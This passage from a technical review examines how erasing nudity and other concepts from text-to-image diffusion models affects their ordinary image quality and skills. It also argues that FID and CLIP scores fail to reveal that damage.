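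Erasing an object can also cause its adjective to end up on another object. If "bench" has been erased, a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird may produce a wooden bird. In prompts like this, the original model gave the attribute to the other object 35% of the time, compared with 52% (UCE) to 61% (SPM) for the edited models. *Six-CD* (2024) similarly found that models drew the harmless parts of a prompt less well when the prompt also contained an erased concept.

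*Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (2026) tries to fix both problems by identifying which subtypes belong to the erased concept and which noun each adjective describes. The paper reports fewer side effects, but its method, like other inference-time guidance, does little for open models.

Saha and colleagues left people out of their benchmark, so it cannot show what erasing nudity does to pictures of them.

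### Counting and positions after nudity erasure

Koma and colleagues erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 17 methods or variants, then gave each model harmless prompts such as "a green banana and a brown dog". They used T2I-CompBench++, which scores eight skills, including giving each object the right colour, putting objects in the right places and drawing the right number of them.

The table shows changes in those scores relative to the original model. "Nudity removed" is the share of prompts that no longer produced nudity, out of 200 I2P prompts that had done so before. ResAlign-u is the version of ResAlign that puts more weight on ordinary use.

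| Method | Nudity removed | Colour | Position | Counting | Average of eight skills | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | – | – | – | – | 17.87 |
| SPM | 59% | −3% | +7% | 0% | 0% | 18.04 |
| UCE | 93.5% | −2% | −22% | −4% | +1% | 18.24 |
| ACE | 99.5% | −2% | −31% | +1% | 0% | 18.34 |
| ResAlign-u | 100% | −9% | −11% | −3% | −3% | 18.49 |
| Receler | 95% | −19% | −23% | −4% | −7% | 18.18 |
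| ESD | 93% | −27% | −26% | −10% | −11% | 17.96 |
| MACE | 89.5% | −26% | −53% | −20% | −17% | 18.82 |
| AdvUnlearn | 100% | −52% | −56% | −50% | −37% | 18.48 |
| SalUn | 100% | −66% | −76% | −51% | −48% | 22.97 |
| EraseDiff | 100% | −97% | −100% | −90% | −84% | 73.11 |

AdvUnlearn, one of the strongest defences against adversarial prompts, lost about half its score for colour and for counting. On GenEval, it drew single objects as well as the original model did (93.1%, against 92.5% for the original), but it drew two objects together only 19.9% of the time, down from 35.1%. It often left out the first object in the prompt. SalUn tended to produce repetitive backgrounds such as brick walls, and EraseDiff put a generic figure in the middle of the picture regardless of the prompt.

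The position scores make the damage look somewhat worse than it is, because the original model was already bad at placing objects. It placed them correctly only 3.3% of the time on GenEval, so a fall to 2.0% counts as a loss of 39%.

The results of Koma and colleagues show a less consistent trade-off between erasure and these skills than they describe. ACE and ResAlign-u removed nearly all the nudity with little drop in the average score, while MACE removed less and its score fell much more. The trade-off may be stricter for resistance to attack, which this study did not test. UCE keeps its drawing skills, but adversarial prompts easily get around it. But Receler, which includes adversarial training, lost only 7%, so a large loss does not seem inevitable. Reward optimization may also avoid the loss, since Kumar and colleagues report gains on GenEval, though their training prompts resembled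 the test.

### Pictures of the body

Erasing nudity from a model is most likely to damage its ordinary pictures of people. Koma and colleagues tested this by rewriting the 200 I2P prompts without the nudity, so that "a naked man" became "a man", and measuring how well the pictures matched the new prompts. The score fell by 2% for UCE, 11% for ResAlign-u, 15% for ACE, 37% for MACE, nearly two-thirds for AdvUnlearn and almost three-quarters for SalUn. Erasure can remove harmless things that often appear alongside nudity, such as the person in a plain portrait, and *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) treats this loss as a separate problem for erasure methods to solve.

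Some methods also remove harmless bare skin. Chen and colleagues reported that SalUn suppressed feet, armpits and bellies even more than breasts, buttocks and genitals. UnHype, which generates a new LoRA adapter for each prompt, cut nudity detections on I2P from 743 to 8 and detections of exposed feet from 63 to 0. Its version for FLUX explicitly replaces "feet" with covered footwear and "belly" with a clothed midsection. Exposed feet and bellies count towards the usual NudeNet total, so covering them improves a method's score without making the model safer.

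In one set of 118 pictures, NudeNet flagged 36 in which Xiang and colleagues, using a stricter check, found no recognizable explicit anatomy. A developer who chooses a method by its NudeNet count may therefore choose one that removes too much.

*Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), which introduced RECE, found that most erasure methods removed female nudity more thoroughly than male nudity. It attributes this to Stable Diffusion, which mostly generates women when the prompt is "nudity". The counts in *UnHype* show the same pattern, with MACE cutting exposed female breasts by 94% and exposed male chests by 79%.

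There is much less evidence about medical and artistic pictures. *UnHype* shows results for five harmless prompts: a nude-coloured dress, a nude lipstick, a nude eyeshadow palette, a naked mole rat and a medical anatomy illustration. The method partly suppressed some of these, apparently because of the words "nude" and "naked". With only two pairs of pictures per prompt, we can tell that this happens but not how often.

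The larger studies cover filters and hosted services. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) ran three classifiers on artworks, counting every artistic nude as safe. The classifiers wrongly flagged 21.5% to 47.9% of a set of censored contemporary works and 7.4% to 35.8% of nudes from the WikiArt collection. In *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), one audited image generator moderated 83% of prompts for artistic nudity in some form. *OVERT* (2025) tested five generators with 4,600 harmless prompts in nine safety categories and found widespread unnecessary refusals.

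These rates don't apply to erased models, which usually draw something else instead of refusing. But a method that fully erases nudity will also stop the model from producing nude paintings. A company can adjust a filter to let art through, whereas someone who downloads an erased model has no such setting.

### Would FID or the CLIP score show the damage?

Many erasure papers base their claim of little harm on FID and CLIP scores for captions from COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, UnHype slightly improved both FID (from 14.10 to 13.45) and CLIP score (from 31.34 to 31.43). *Semantic Surgery* (2025), which steers generation, reports that FID improved from 14.04 to 12.2. *SACE* (2026) concludes from a CLIP score near the baseline that harmless prompts are "perfectly preserved" in a newer autoregressive model.

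FID cannot support such a conclusion because it ignores the prompts. Giving every generated picture the wrong caption would not change the score. FID therefore worsens very little when a model draws a beautiful dog but leaves out the banana that the prompt also asked for.

FID can miss large losses in a model's skills, as results from Koma and colleagues show. AdvUnlearn and ResAlign-u have almost the same FID, 18.48 and 18.49, but AdvUnlearn lost 37% of its average score on the eight skills and ResAlign-u lost 3%. FID did reflect the collapse of EraseDiff and, to a lesser extent, SalUn's problems.

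COCO is also poorly suited to detecting damage to concepts closely related to an erased one. Gandikota and colleagues noted that COCO contains no nudity, and suggested this as one reason ESD's FID was better than the original model's. When Moon and colleagues used ESD to erase nudity, violence and disturbing content, FID rose only from 13.2 to 15.7, while the share of pictures that correctly showed closely related concepts fell from 61% to 12%. A developer may be happy to lose some of those concepts, but a drop that large probably includes many harmless ones.

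The CLIP score does take the prompt into account, so it should detect a missing banana more often. It is less suited to checking details, because it reduces the prompt and the picture to one vector each. For the prompt "a green banana beside a brown dog", a picture with the colors swapped may score nearly as well as the correct one. The measured drop also depends on which prompts are used. AdvUnlearn's CLIP score fell by 7% to 10% on COCO captions in the two comparisons in *UnHype*, but by 23% on the harmless prompts from Six-CD that Koma and colleagues used.

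A more direct test is to ask a vision-language model specific questions about each picture, such as whether there is a dog and whether it is brown. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) includes one such test, TIFA, in a public toolkit that runs 12 erasure methods under the same conditions. The toolkit's methods still target Stable Diffusion 1.4, so it does not yet cover newer models. For FLUX, *UnHype* reports only FID and CLIP scores. These can reveal severe damage, as with UCE, which worsened FID from 21.3 to 30.7 and lowered the CLIP score from 30.9 to 24.6. UnHype's own scores on FLUX stayed close to the original model's, but such scores can miss damage. AdvUnlearn also had a good FID on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but it did poorly on prompts for two objects.
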